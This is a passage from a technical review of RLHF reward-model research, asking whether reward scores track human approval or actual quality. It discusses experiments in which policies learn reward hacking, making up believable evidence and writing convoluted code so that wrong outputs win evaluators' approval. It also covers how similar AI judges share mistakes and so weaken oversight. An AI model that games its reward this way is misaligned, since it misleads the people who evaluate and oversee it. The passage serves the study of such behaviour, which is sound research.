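| Spotting false claims (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 80.5% (true labels) |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one crowd worker per comparison) |

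The TruthfulQA result is the strongest support here for the reply. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, so a model that labelled claims by how many people believe them should do badly. The blogger task also supports the reply, because human judges scored only 60%. Base models evidently contain concepts that are more accurate than common opinion, and can apply them without any human labels. Wen and colleagues can't rule out that Llama saw the benchmarks during pretraining, although its accuracy before the procedure was close to chance on most of them.

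In these experiments, however, the prompt gave the model an important hint by asking whether each claim was true. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss includes no such instruction. It fits the reward model to human choices, and where truth and popularity differ, popularity may predict those choices better.

The Alpaca result is harder to interpret because the test labels are majority votes of four people. The higher accuracy means that the model's own labels matched the human majority more often than a model trained on individual people's labels did. The latent concept could be helpfulness, but it could just as well be "what most people would prefer", in which case the experiment supports the counter-reply.

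Wen and colleagues also tested a preference that no model could guess, that poems mentioning the sun are always better, and accuracy was no better than chance. A reward model can learn a quirk peculiar to one team of raters only from their labels, though its pretrained base may already contain mistakes that most people make. Errors in the model's own labels did less harm than an equal number of random errors, even though random errors were among the easiest to overcome in the weak-to-strong experiments. Presumably most of the errors in its own labels were mistakes the model would have made anyway.

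The method also worked for a commercial model. Wen and colleagues trained one reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 self-labelled comparisons and another on high-quality human labels, then trained a policy against each. The two policies scored about the same on average, with the self-labelled one better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But the judge was the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison mostly measures how well each policy satisfied another learned standard. On a benchmark that tested the reward models directly, the Sonnet model trained on human labels scored higher. On two difficult test sets where most of the reward models were close to chance, the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Careful labels can evidently bring out, or teach, things that a search for coherence misses.

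*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied the method to moral judgments. One of its benchmarks, Norm Bank, collects crowd workers' opinions about everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, and its makers present it as a description of what people think. The labels that four base models generated themselves matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time, at least as often as labels from models trained on the crowd's judgments.

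Alizadeh and colleagues interpret this as a latent capacity for moral reasoning. A simpler interpretation is that the models have learned what people usually say about quitting without notice. On a second benchmark, one model's own labels were 96% accurate for commonsense morality but only 60% for questions about which outcome is more pleasant. That fits the simpler interpretation, since everyday verdicts are probably the most common ones in internet text, although comparing outcomes may just be harder. On either interpretation, a base model can reproduce much of a crowd's judgment before it is trained on any of the crowd's labels, and the counter-reply depends on this.

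## Scores for answers that look better than they are

A pretrained base model can contain both the right answer and the popular one, so researchers have to test which of them affects the finished reward model's scores. The test is informative when approval and quality favour different answers, or when a surface cue predicts something different from both.

### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing. The study used two 7-billion-parameter language models on tasks with checkable answers. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

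People then judged 250 outputs per task from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

For the story questions, the researchers trained separate policies against two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on human verdicts about arguments on similar questions. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem (problems had 34 tests on average). They based this rule on how the students tested programs, and it correlated better with the students' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

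| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After RLHF, the story model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and some passed every test the student wrote.

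Human approval rose along with the policies' scores, although the policies never trained on these evaluators' judgments. This would not have happened if the policies had only exploited quirks of the reward, so the rewards must have reinforced something that also persuades people.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness, rewarding them for choosing the right answer or passing every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer additional wrong outputs than under the flawed rewards. But approval rose only slightly or fell, so a more accurate policy can look no better to its raters. The model that answered questions about stories was not rewarded for writing better arguments, and readers often marked its answers "unsure".

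### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code for the story experiments cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of examples the policy couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models never received the story, so they could score an argument on little besides how convincing it sounded.

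The original researchers replied that they did this deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long document. That is true of some rating work, but their own evaluators had the story and the reward models didn't. These results therefore can't show what a reward model does when it has the evidence but its raters overlook it.

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1, gave both networks the full story and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the stories again, the policy did little better than chance, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

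This rerun covers one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. It shows that training against a reward model built from ordinary preferences can make a policy answer correctly much more often, which supports the sensitivity claim. But a reward model that only predicted the approval of raters who usually notice the right answer would have had the same effect. Testing the blind-spot claim would require the questions on which hurried readers prefer the wrong answer, and nobody identified those.

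The programming result is stronger, but it has problems too. The experiment truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the students. Because the reward was a pair of tests, the result is evidence about training on a flawed reward rather than about what reward models learn.

### One cue at a time

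Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for features that reward models score highly but people don't like. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They compared two rewritten versions of each answer, as in the *RATE* method, to cancel out accidental changes. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores of four open reward models.

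The reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. They disagreed with people about 15% of the time on list formatting, but more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and at −0.12 with people's choices.

These scores seem to follow the cue itself rather than approval or quality. A reward model that predicted approval would match the majority judgment, and one that tracked quality wouldn't score a string of vague claims above a specific answer about research.

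Some of the 39.4% is noise, however. Suppose each judge sides with the prevailing opinion 70% of the time. A majority of three will miss that opinion on about 22% of pairs, so even a perfect predictor of approval would appear wrong that often. Judges could also declare a tie, which the measure counts as a vote against the exaggerated answer. But random error in the verdicts can't by itself push disagreement above 50%.

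A more serious complication is that these judges weren't the raters who labelled the training data, and approval means the judgment of those raters. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Although this preference is slight, a perfect predictor of those raters would favour the answer with jargon if it had no other information. The jargon result might therefore come from accurately predicting the raters instead of the judges. It might also come from a coincidence in the data, if the answers with jargon were more expert in other ways.

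The reward models' preference for vague answers is harder to explain this way. Vagueness correlated with human choices about as strongly in the training data as among the new judges, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to account for the preference. It may come from the pretrained base, since *GENIES* found that reward models tend to favour text to which their base model assigns high probability, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test that.

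The researchers tested a remedy by fine-tuning the reward models on additional training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and disagreement on vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. Disagreement on sycophancy rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already chose flattering answers less often than people did and the new data pushed them further in that direction. Developers can reduce a feature's influence this way, but someone has to identify the feature first.

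RM-Bench, a public benchmark, tests whether style can outweigh correctness in a reward model's scores. Each pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one, and the style favours the correct answer in the easy condition and the wrong answer in the hard one. A model that scored only correctness would do equally well in both. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that an older 27-billion-parameter reward model chose the correct answer 88.9% of the time in the easy condition and 42.1% in the hard one, so better presentation was often enough to reverse its ranking.

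The best of the new Skywork models scored 97.6% and 93.5%. Reward models evidently vary in their sensitivity to style, even when trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The benchmark doesn't record how often raters would be fooled by the stylish wrong answers, so an old model's failures could be accurate predictions of approval or a crude preference for formatting.

### Separate tests for preference and correctness

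Another approach is to test reward models separately on human preferences and on answers with verified correctness, then compare how the models rank on each. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) provides both tests. The first contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares anonymous chatbots. The second contains 81,760 answers to exam questions, mathematics, code and precise instructions, each with a verifiable label.

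They also included a baseline that ignores everything except length. Chance is 50% on both tests.

| Reward model | Agrees with human votes (hard prompts) | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% |
| Length only | 59.8% | 46% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% |

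The length baseline predicted human votes better than five trained reward models, but its accuracy on correctness was below chance. OffsetBias, a reward model trained on data meant to reduce such biases, was slightly worse than the length baseline at predicting votes but came second among trained reward models on correctness. Across the nine trained reward models with scores on both tests, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.4 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation).

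Later results suggest that the divergence between preference and correctness scores depends on the models. In the figures in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.25 for eight older open reward models. Two generative models, DeepSeek-GRM-27B and J1-Llama-70B, predict human votes almost equally well, at 65.3% and 66.3%, but score 60.4% and 72.9% on correctness. Among the eight new Skywork models, the correlation is about 0.98, and the best of them leads both tests, with 79.8% on preference and 87.2% on correctness.

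The eight models share their curated training data and differ mostly in size and base model, so the more capable ones probably do better at everything. The people who checked the data also had to look up factual claims with a search engine and run code before judging it. Approval given after such checks is closer to quality than a quick vote is, so learning to predict that approval should also help a model predict quality.

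Neither pattern shows which property a score tracks. The preference test and the correctness test use different answers, so no answer pair has both a human vote and a verified label. A reward model could score 87% on correctness because raters would get the same 87% right. To test the blind-spot claim, researchers would need both labels on every pair and would then examine only the pairs where the labels disagree. Those pairs are a small part of most datasets, so they are expensive to collect.

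Newer benchmarks have similar limits. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) still reports preference and correctness separately. The paper's reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer, and the distribution has more distinct peaks when people disagree more about the answer. There is no obvious reason why a network that tracked only quality would represent disagreement between raters, so this is modest evidence that the model contains information about approval.

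Malik and colleagues report that only one category in RewardBench 2, precise instruction following, is checked by programs. Several language models acting as judges help set the factuality labels, and majority voting decides the mathematics labels, so the benchmark's standard of correctness partly depends on other models' approval. The program-checked category was also one of the hardest. In the Skywork comparison, seven conventional reward models scored between 37% and 45% on it, although all seven scored above 86% at spotting answers that stay on topic, possibly because raters easily notice an off-topic answer but seldom check whether a reply obeys an exact formatting rule.

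*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative and persuasive texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length, so that choosing between them is a matter of taste. Reward models that score around 95% on the original RewardBench do much worse here, and 27-billion-parameter models are no more reliable than 8-billion-parameter ones. Models that reason in writing before giving a verdict did about 29 percentage points better than those that output a score directly. Many reward models evidently predict approval poorly without objective clues, which is a problem for the view that their scores are predictions of approval.

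### Good scores without the question

Surface cues can affect a reward model's scores even when no rater's opinion is involved. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics reward models trained on labels for whether a solution was correct, in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They deleted parts of the input and measured how much the score changed.

Deleting the question changed the reward model's score less than deleting half of the solution did, and leaving only the final answer changed it most. Deleting the question also had little effect on the accuracy of the solutions chosen using the reward model. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 64.4% on four test sets without a reward model. Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions raised the average to 66.5%, or to 66.1% with the question deleted.

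Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent and don't check that it solves the problem. Their evidence doesn't settle this. Solutions usually restate the question's numbers and goal, so a careful person who saw only the solution could often guess the problem and find the mistake.

The reward models used the question when it was provided. Replacing its numbers with random ones changed the scores much more than deleting the question did, presumably because the solution then contradicted it. The models probably miss tidy solutions to a slightly different problem when a restatement of the question hides the change. A mathematics model that was not trained against the score rarely writes such solutions, so missing them has almost no effect on best-of-16 selection. Training a policy against the score can make them more common.

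### How a policy finds the errors

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy keeps raising its score after its answers have stopped improving. Random errors in the score aren't enough to explain it. Suppose

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and have bell-shaped distributions with mean zero. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

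If quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better than a typical answer. Selecting high-scoring answers favors those whose errors raised their scores, an effect known as regressional Goodhart, but average quality still rises with the score. It falls only if the largest errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, 63 were correct, and raters found 67 convincing, of which 55 were correct and 12 wrong. Suppose that two of the 12 are exceptionally persuasive. A reward model gives these two a score of 2, the other convincing answers 1, and the unconvincing answers 0. Best-of-N sampling from this mixture gives:

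| Answers sampled | Average score of the winner | Winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 63% |
| 4 | 1.07 | 77% |
| 16 | 1.28 | 61% |
| 64 | 1.73 | 23% |

Mild selection helps because convincing answers are usually correct. As N grows, selection increasingly picks the two answers on which approval and quality differ most. Raters would be satisfied throughout, since they find nearly every winner convincing from N = 4 onwards. A developer who saw only the scores and the raters' verdicts would think the answers were steadily improving.

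In the best-known experiment on this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The large model's scores for the policies' answers rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Because the large model stood in for the raters, this shows that the smaller models' scores no longer tracked rater approval itself. This failure is different from the one in the table, and it counts against the idea that a reward model predicts its raters' judgments on all answers.

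Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured quality directly by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on mathematics problems with known answers. They rewarded the policy according to a smaller Gemini model's verdict on each solution. The policy's reward kept rising during training, but its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The judge also became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The decline was faster with a weaker judge.

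The judge was a prompted general-purpose language model, not a dedicated reward model, and the researchers kept it unchanged throughout. Its verdicts served as the approval in this experiment, and the policy learned to get approval for wrong answers.

When the researchers added a second player that criticised each solution before the verdict, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so it needed a limit because a judge that overrates length will overrate long criticisms as well as long solutions.

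A reward model's accuracy on an ordinary test set is a poor guide to whether it has these problems. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. A test set contains answers from before optimisation, when extreme errors are rare.

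Frick and colleagues trained one policy with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 public votes on the results. Four of the nine policies were no more popular than the model they started from. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category of prompts predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, which fits the idea that a policy learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The policy trained with OffsetBias beat the starting model, even though OffsetBias itself performed poorly on human votes.

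### When the same scores fit both explanations

A developer can't rely on the training data to show what a score tracks. *RRM* (2024) gives an example in which the longer answer wins 80% of comparisons, so a reward model can be 80% accurate just by counting tokens. The paper proves that standard training can't always distinguish a cue that influences preferences from one that merely accompanies better answers. Edited pairs can distinguish the two for length, because anyone can lengthen an answer without changing its content.

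Approval and quality are harder to separate. One reward model might track quality where its base model has the relevant knowledge and rely on presentation elsewhere, while another predicts what raters will think. Both give a low score to an error that everyone notices. Both also give a high score to the dangerous drug combination if the first model's base never learned about the interaction. A high score for a bad answer doesn't prove that a reward model predicts approval, since one that tracks quality but lacks the relevant knowledge can give the same score.

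A success is also ambiguous. Suppose the reward model gives the dangerous answer a low score although most of its generalist raters liked it. It may be using information about the drugs, or it may be predicting the judgments of raters more careful than the real ones, perhaps because some pharmacists contributed labels or because the base model's training text included pharmacists' responses to such advice. The two explanations imply different scores only for answers that would fool the careful raters too.

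Test makers have trouble supplying those answers. Somebody has to know that an answer is wrong to include it in a benchmark as a wrong answer, and a model that predicts the judgment of similar people will pass. Program checks and formal proofs extend the tests to errors that no person would spot, but only on tasks where they are available. On other tasks, researchers can keep adding tests for blind spots they have discovered, but a model that tracks quality imperfectly and one that predicts approval well enough can agree on all of them.

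## Labels from experts, AI judges and correctness checks

A reward model that predicts approval is limited by the quality of that approval, so an obvious response to the approval argument is to get better labels. Developers can hire specialists, have a language model judge the answers, or run a program that tests them. The argument implies that a network trained on any of these labels will learn to predict whatever produced them, so whether it still predicts approval depends on the source. A model trained on pharmacists' opinions of drug combinations does, while one trained on test results predicts whether a program returns the right output.

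### How much experts help

In SummEval, a 2021 dataset, three experts and five crowdworkers rated each of 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared both groups' ratings with scores from AI judges. The largest judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, but at only 0.03–0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

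Carelessness among the crowdworkers can't explain this, because any one worker's ratings predicted the average of the other four quite well (a correlation of about 0.62). But the experts' ratings predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge's scores did. Differences between the summarization systems explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' ratings and about 1% in the crowd's. A reward model trained on the crowd's ratings would have reliable labels but learn almost nothing about which summaries the experts think are good. Expertise may not account for the whole difference, since the experts worked in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores in the second, while the crowdworkers had a single round.

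Specialist labels also depend on finding actual specialists. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" was singular or plural. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English were 68.5% accurate and other crowdworkers 69.0%, while a group of local students reached 80.8%.

For blind spots, what matters is whether experts prefer the flawed answer or merely fail to notice the flaw. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, had 18 software developers compare pairs of programs. Tests, a count of processor instructions or a security analyser had already established which program was better. The majority verdict of three developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security, with a tie counting as half. Separating the ties from the mistakes gives a different picture:

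| | Chose the better program | Tie | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| **Efficiency** | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| **Security** | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The low security score comes almost entirely from pairs in which the developers saw no difference. When they chose, they were correct in about 87% of cases. A reward model learns little about security from ties, but it doesn't learn to prefer the vulnerable program. Efficiency is the bigger problem, because the developers preferred the slower program in about one pair in five. If those slower programs share a recognisable feature, a reward model could learn to prefer slower programs too.

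Presentation also influences specialists. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences between chatbots, found that bold text and lists affected their choices. The effect on the overall ranking was small, since ratings with and without a correction for style correlated at 0.96.

Experts also disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. The physicians split in 22.5% of cases, and very little of this came from some being stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better prompts could therefore remove some of the disagreement, but missing context and ambiguous phrasing explain only about 3% of the variation.

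Raters sometimes disagree about what makes an answer good. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to messages about mental health. The reliability of their ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they had different clinical priorities, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, RLHF assumes that combining the judgments of raters who disagree recovers a true signal. Here, averaging would produce a compromise that might not match any psychiatrist's view, and adding more psychiatrists would only make the estimate of that compromise more precise.

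Clearer instructions can help experts agree when a question has a definite answer. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports that three experts, offered $250 an hour, all agreed about correctness 61% of the time at first and 75% of the time after the instructions were improved.

### Giving raters help

Helping an ordinary rater with a critique, a debate or a search engine is cheaper than hiring an expert. In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on a judge's verdicts and training on the known answers. The judge was a language model, so a person might benefit more or less.

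In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where their answer differed from a model's. They could read the model's reasoning when it was available, then keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. They switched more often when the topic was further from their specialty. Switching is sensible if the model is usually right, but it makes the labels on those topics reflect the model's answers more, and those are the topics where experts are least able to catch a bad explanation.

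It is safer to give raters evidence they can check for themselves. A rater who runs a program and sees it delete a file doesn't have to trust whoever suggested the test. Such evidence brings actual approval closer to informed approval and helps raters catch problems they would otherwise miss. A reward model trained on the resulting labels would still learn any mistakes that remain.

### AI judges and written principles

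In AI feedback, a language model replaces the rater. Developers write a set of principles, sometimes called a constitution, and ask the model which of two answers follows them better. The model's choices become the labels. Rubrics serve a similar purpose but are more detailed.

An AI judge's labels depend heavily on its instructions and working method. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama as a judge on a general preference dataset. It matched 52% of the dataset's labels when it had to answer immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. Training on the preference data raised agreement to about 74%.

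Written principles make the standard explicit, but the label reflects the judge's interpretation of them. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two models score the SummEval summaries against a rubric. On fluency, both models disagreed with the experts more than chance would predict. The researchers suspect that their rubric contributed, because it required summaries to have no formatting problems and every summary in the dataset is in lower case. The rubric can't be the whole explanation, since crowdworkers also disagreed with the experts on fluency.

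An AI judge can also be better than people on one criterion and worse on another. On the code pairs that the developers judged, Llama 3.1 405B, the AI judge that scored highest on correctness, chose the wrong program in 28% of the correctness pairs, compared with 6% for the developers. But it chose the vulnerable program in only 1% of the security pairs and declared no ties. Llama 3.1 405B dates from 2024, and current models are much better at code, so these error rates are out of date.

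Liu and colleagues normally removed comments from the programs before judging them. When they left the comments in, two judges they had trained became 4 and 6 percentage points less accurate at judging correctness. They suggest that reassuring comments can make faulty code look good.

The order in which an AI judge sees two answers also affects which one it prefers. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that this effect causes gaps of 8–24% between two measures of accuracy, and gaps of 10–45% for judges fine-tuned for the task. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't have this bias, and developers can reduce it in other judges by presenting each pair in both orders.

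Many developers combine experts with AI judges. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a method in which expert panels set the standard and calibrate AI judges, which then work alone. A reward model trained on such labels would predict a language model's imitation of the experts' judgments.

### Mistakes that judges share

A second AI judge can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four AI judges to assess the same legal answers, and swapping one judge's labels for another's reversed only 1.2% of the preference pairs. The labels seem to depend little on the choice of judge, but judges that made the same mistakes would agree just as well.

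Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models' mistakes overlap:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 94%, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. They are then wrong together on 7% of questions. Each judge makes mistakes on 10%, so the second judge fails to flag 70% of the first one's mistakes. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.)

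Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' written answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because better models resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35–0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama scored 51% and the small Qwen 41%.

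If a judge and a policy both treat the same false claim as true, the policy will keep making the claim and the judge will mark it correct wherever it appears. Training the policy against that judge then rewards the mistake, even if the judge shows no favouritism.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These models are now old, and the result is a correlation, so it may not hold for current models. If the trend has continued, adding judges helps less as the judges improve.

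Shared mistakes are hard to find because developers usually look for disagreement. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts label the cases on which several models differ. This uses the experts' time efficiently, but they never see the mistakes that all the models make. If they also reviewed a random sample of unanimous cases, they would catch some of these mistakes, provided that they don't make them too.

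### What a check can verify

A verified label comes from a procedure. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one, an answer key is used to check a final number, and a proof checker examines every step. The approval argument's first premise fails for these labels, but the mathematics of the loss still applies, so the reward model should learn to predict whether an answer will pass the check. This amounts to predicting correctness only to the extent that the check is complete.

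Test suites are often incomplete. The two easy tests that Wen, Zhong and colleagues used as a reward are an extreme case, but longer suites also miss bugs. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, a program containing it passes 34 randomly chosen tests about 71% of the time and 300 tests about 5% of the time. If the bug appears only when a file name contains a space, and no test uses such a name, the program passes however many tests there are.

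Even so, an incomplete test suite does less harm than raters with a blind spot, who can prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one. A correct program passes every valid test, so a program with a hidden bug can at best get the same label. A reward model that has learned from other examples to recognise similar bugs may still score the correct program higher.

Some checks favor wrong answers. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The supporting document gives the novel's publication year, 1949. A check against that document would pass the answer "1949" and fail the correct answer, 1948. A reward model trained on this check would learn the same mistake as one trained on raters who had read only that document.

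### Combining preferences with correctness

Most answers have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, combine an ordinary reward model with separate checks:

reward = λ × preference score + sum of (weight × check result)

They set λ and all the weights to 1. A language model first selects the checks a prompt needs. To check formatting and length, another model writes a short Python program that returns 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. To check facts, a model finds the claims where two answers differ, gathers evidence about them, and scores each answer.

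The best version raised overall accuracy on three benchmarks from 56.5% to 72.5%. On RM-Bench pairs where style favours the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 60.2%. A correctness signal can evidently outweigh a preference for style, although it still failed on about 40% of those pairs.

Only the formatting check is a check in the strict sense. By default, the factual check takes its evidence from a language model's memory, so its result is another AI judge's opinion. Using a search engine instead lowered overall accuracy slightly, to 70.3%, possibly because the search results contained irrelevant material.

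The labels in Ma and colleagues' own method come from people. One annotator marks whether each sentence of an answer agrees with the supporting documents. A second, who may search the web and consult reference works, decides whether the sentence is true and explains why. The reward model learns to produce the same sequence of judgments. It identified the worst answer to a question 36% of the time, or 37% after further training with reinforcement learning, compared with 32% for a reward model trained on one score per answer. The method usefully separates agreement with a source from truth, but its "correctness" labels still record what well-equipped raters approve.

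Written reasons can also make expert labels more informative. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the expert took to mean characters. The expert preferred answer B, partly because answer A exceeded the limit and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and gave three of the expert's four reasons. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but gave none of the expert's reasons and instead cited the answer's emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters". Both models get the same accuracy score on this example because they chose the same answer.

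Wang and colleagues then trained generative reward models on expert preferences in two ways. One version earned a reward for matching the expert's verdict. The other earned

reward = match with the expert's reasons × match with the expert's verdict

The first factor is higher when the matching reasons come early in the model's list. If an expert gave four reasons and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the factor is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. The whole reward is zero if the verdict is wrong.

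Training on verdicts alone made the model's stated reasons worse. The share of the experts' reasons that the model recovered fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its own reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Training with the combined reward raised the share of experts' reasons recovered to 37%. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 79.1% with the combined reward and 70.0% when trained on verdicts alone.

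Expert labels may not be enough, because a network can learn to match experts' verdicts by using cues the experts would reject, and then do worse on new questions. A model's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict, but here better reasons came with better verdicts. The reasons still come from people, so a mistake in an expert's reasoning would also earn a reward.

### From checkable tasks to everything else

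Programs can't verify the answers to most of what people ask a chatbot. Verified labels from mathematics and code can help with legal advice or essays only if the reward model learns something from them that also applies to those tasks.

Verified labels can separate truth from popularity, which ordinary ratings can't do. Suppose that raters choose the correct answer to a set of misleading probability puzzles only 30% of the time, while labels from an answer key are always correct. In the earlier calculation with competing concepts, each verified label multiplies the odds in favour of correctness over popular opinion by 1/0.3, and ten labels multiply them by about 170,000. A network that had both concepts available would quickly learn to reward correctness instead of popular opinion on these puzzles.

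A reward model trained on correctness labels for puzzles might still track rater approval on other tasks, since doing so fits the same labels. The labels also fit a model that judges solutions by whether each line follows from the previous one. When Xu and colleagues tested mathematics reward models trained on correctness labels, deleting the question hardly affected which solutions the models selected. A model that has mainly learned to recognise coherent working could give high scores to a coherent essay with a false premise.

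A clean experiment would train a reward model only on verified labels, then test it on questions outside mathematics and code where ordinary raters usually prefer the wrong answer. Published experiments test parts of this. Mahan and colleagues trained judges on either general preferences or mathematics, code and logic. They report that generative reward models matched Bradley–Terry ones on familiar data and did 10–45% better on unfamiliar data. This suggests that a reward model's form affects how well it generalizes, but it doesn't show that the model learned to track correctness.

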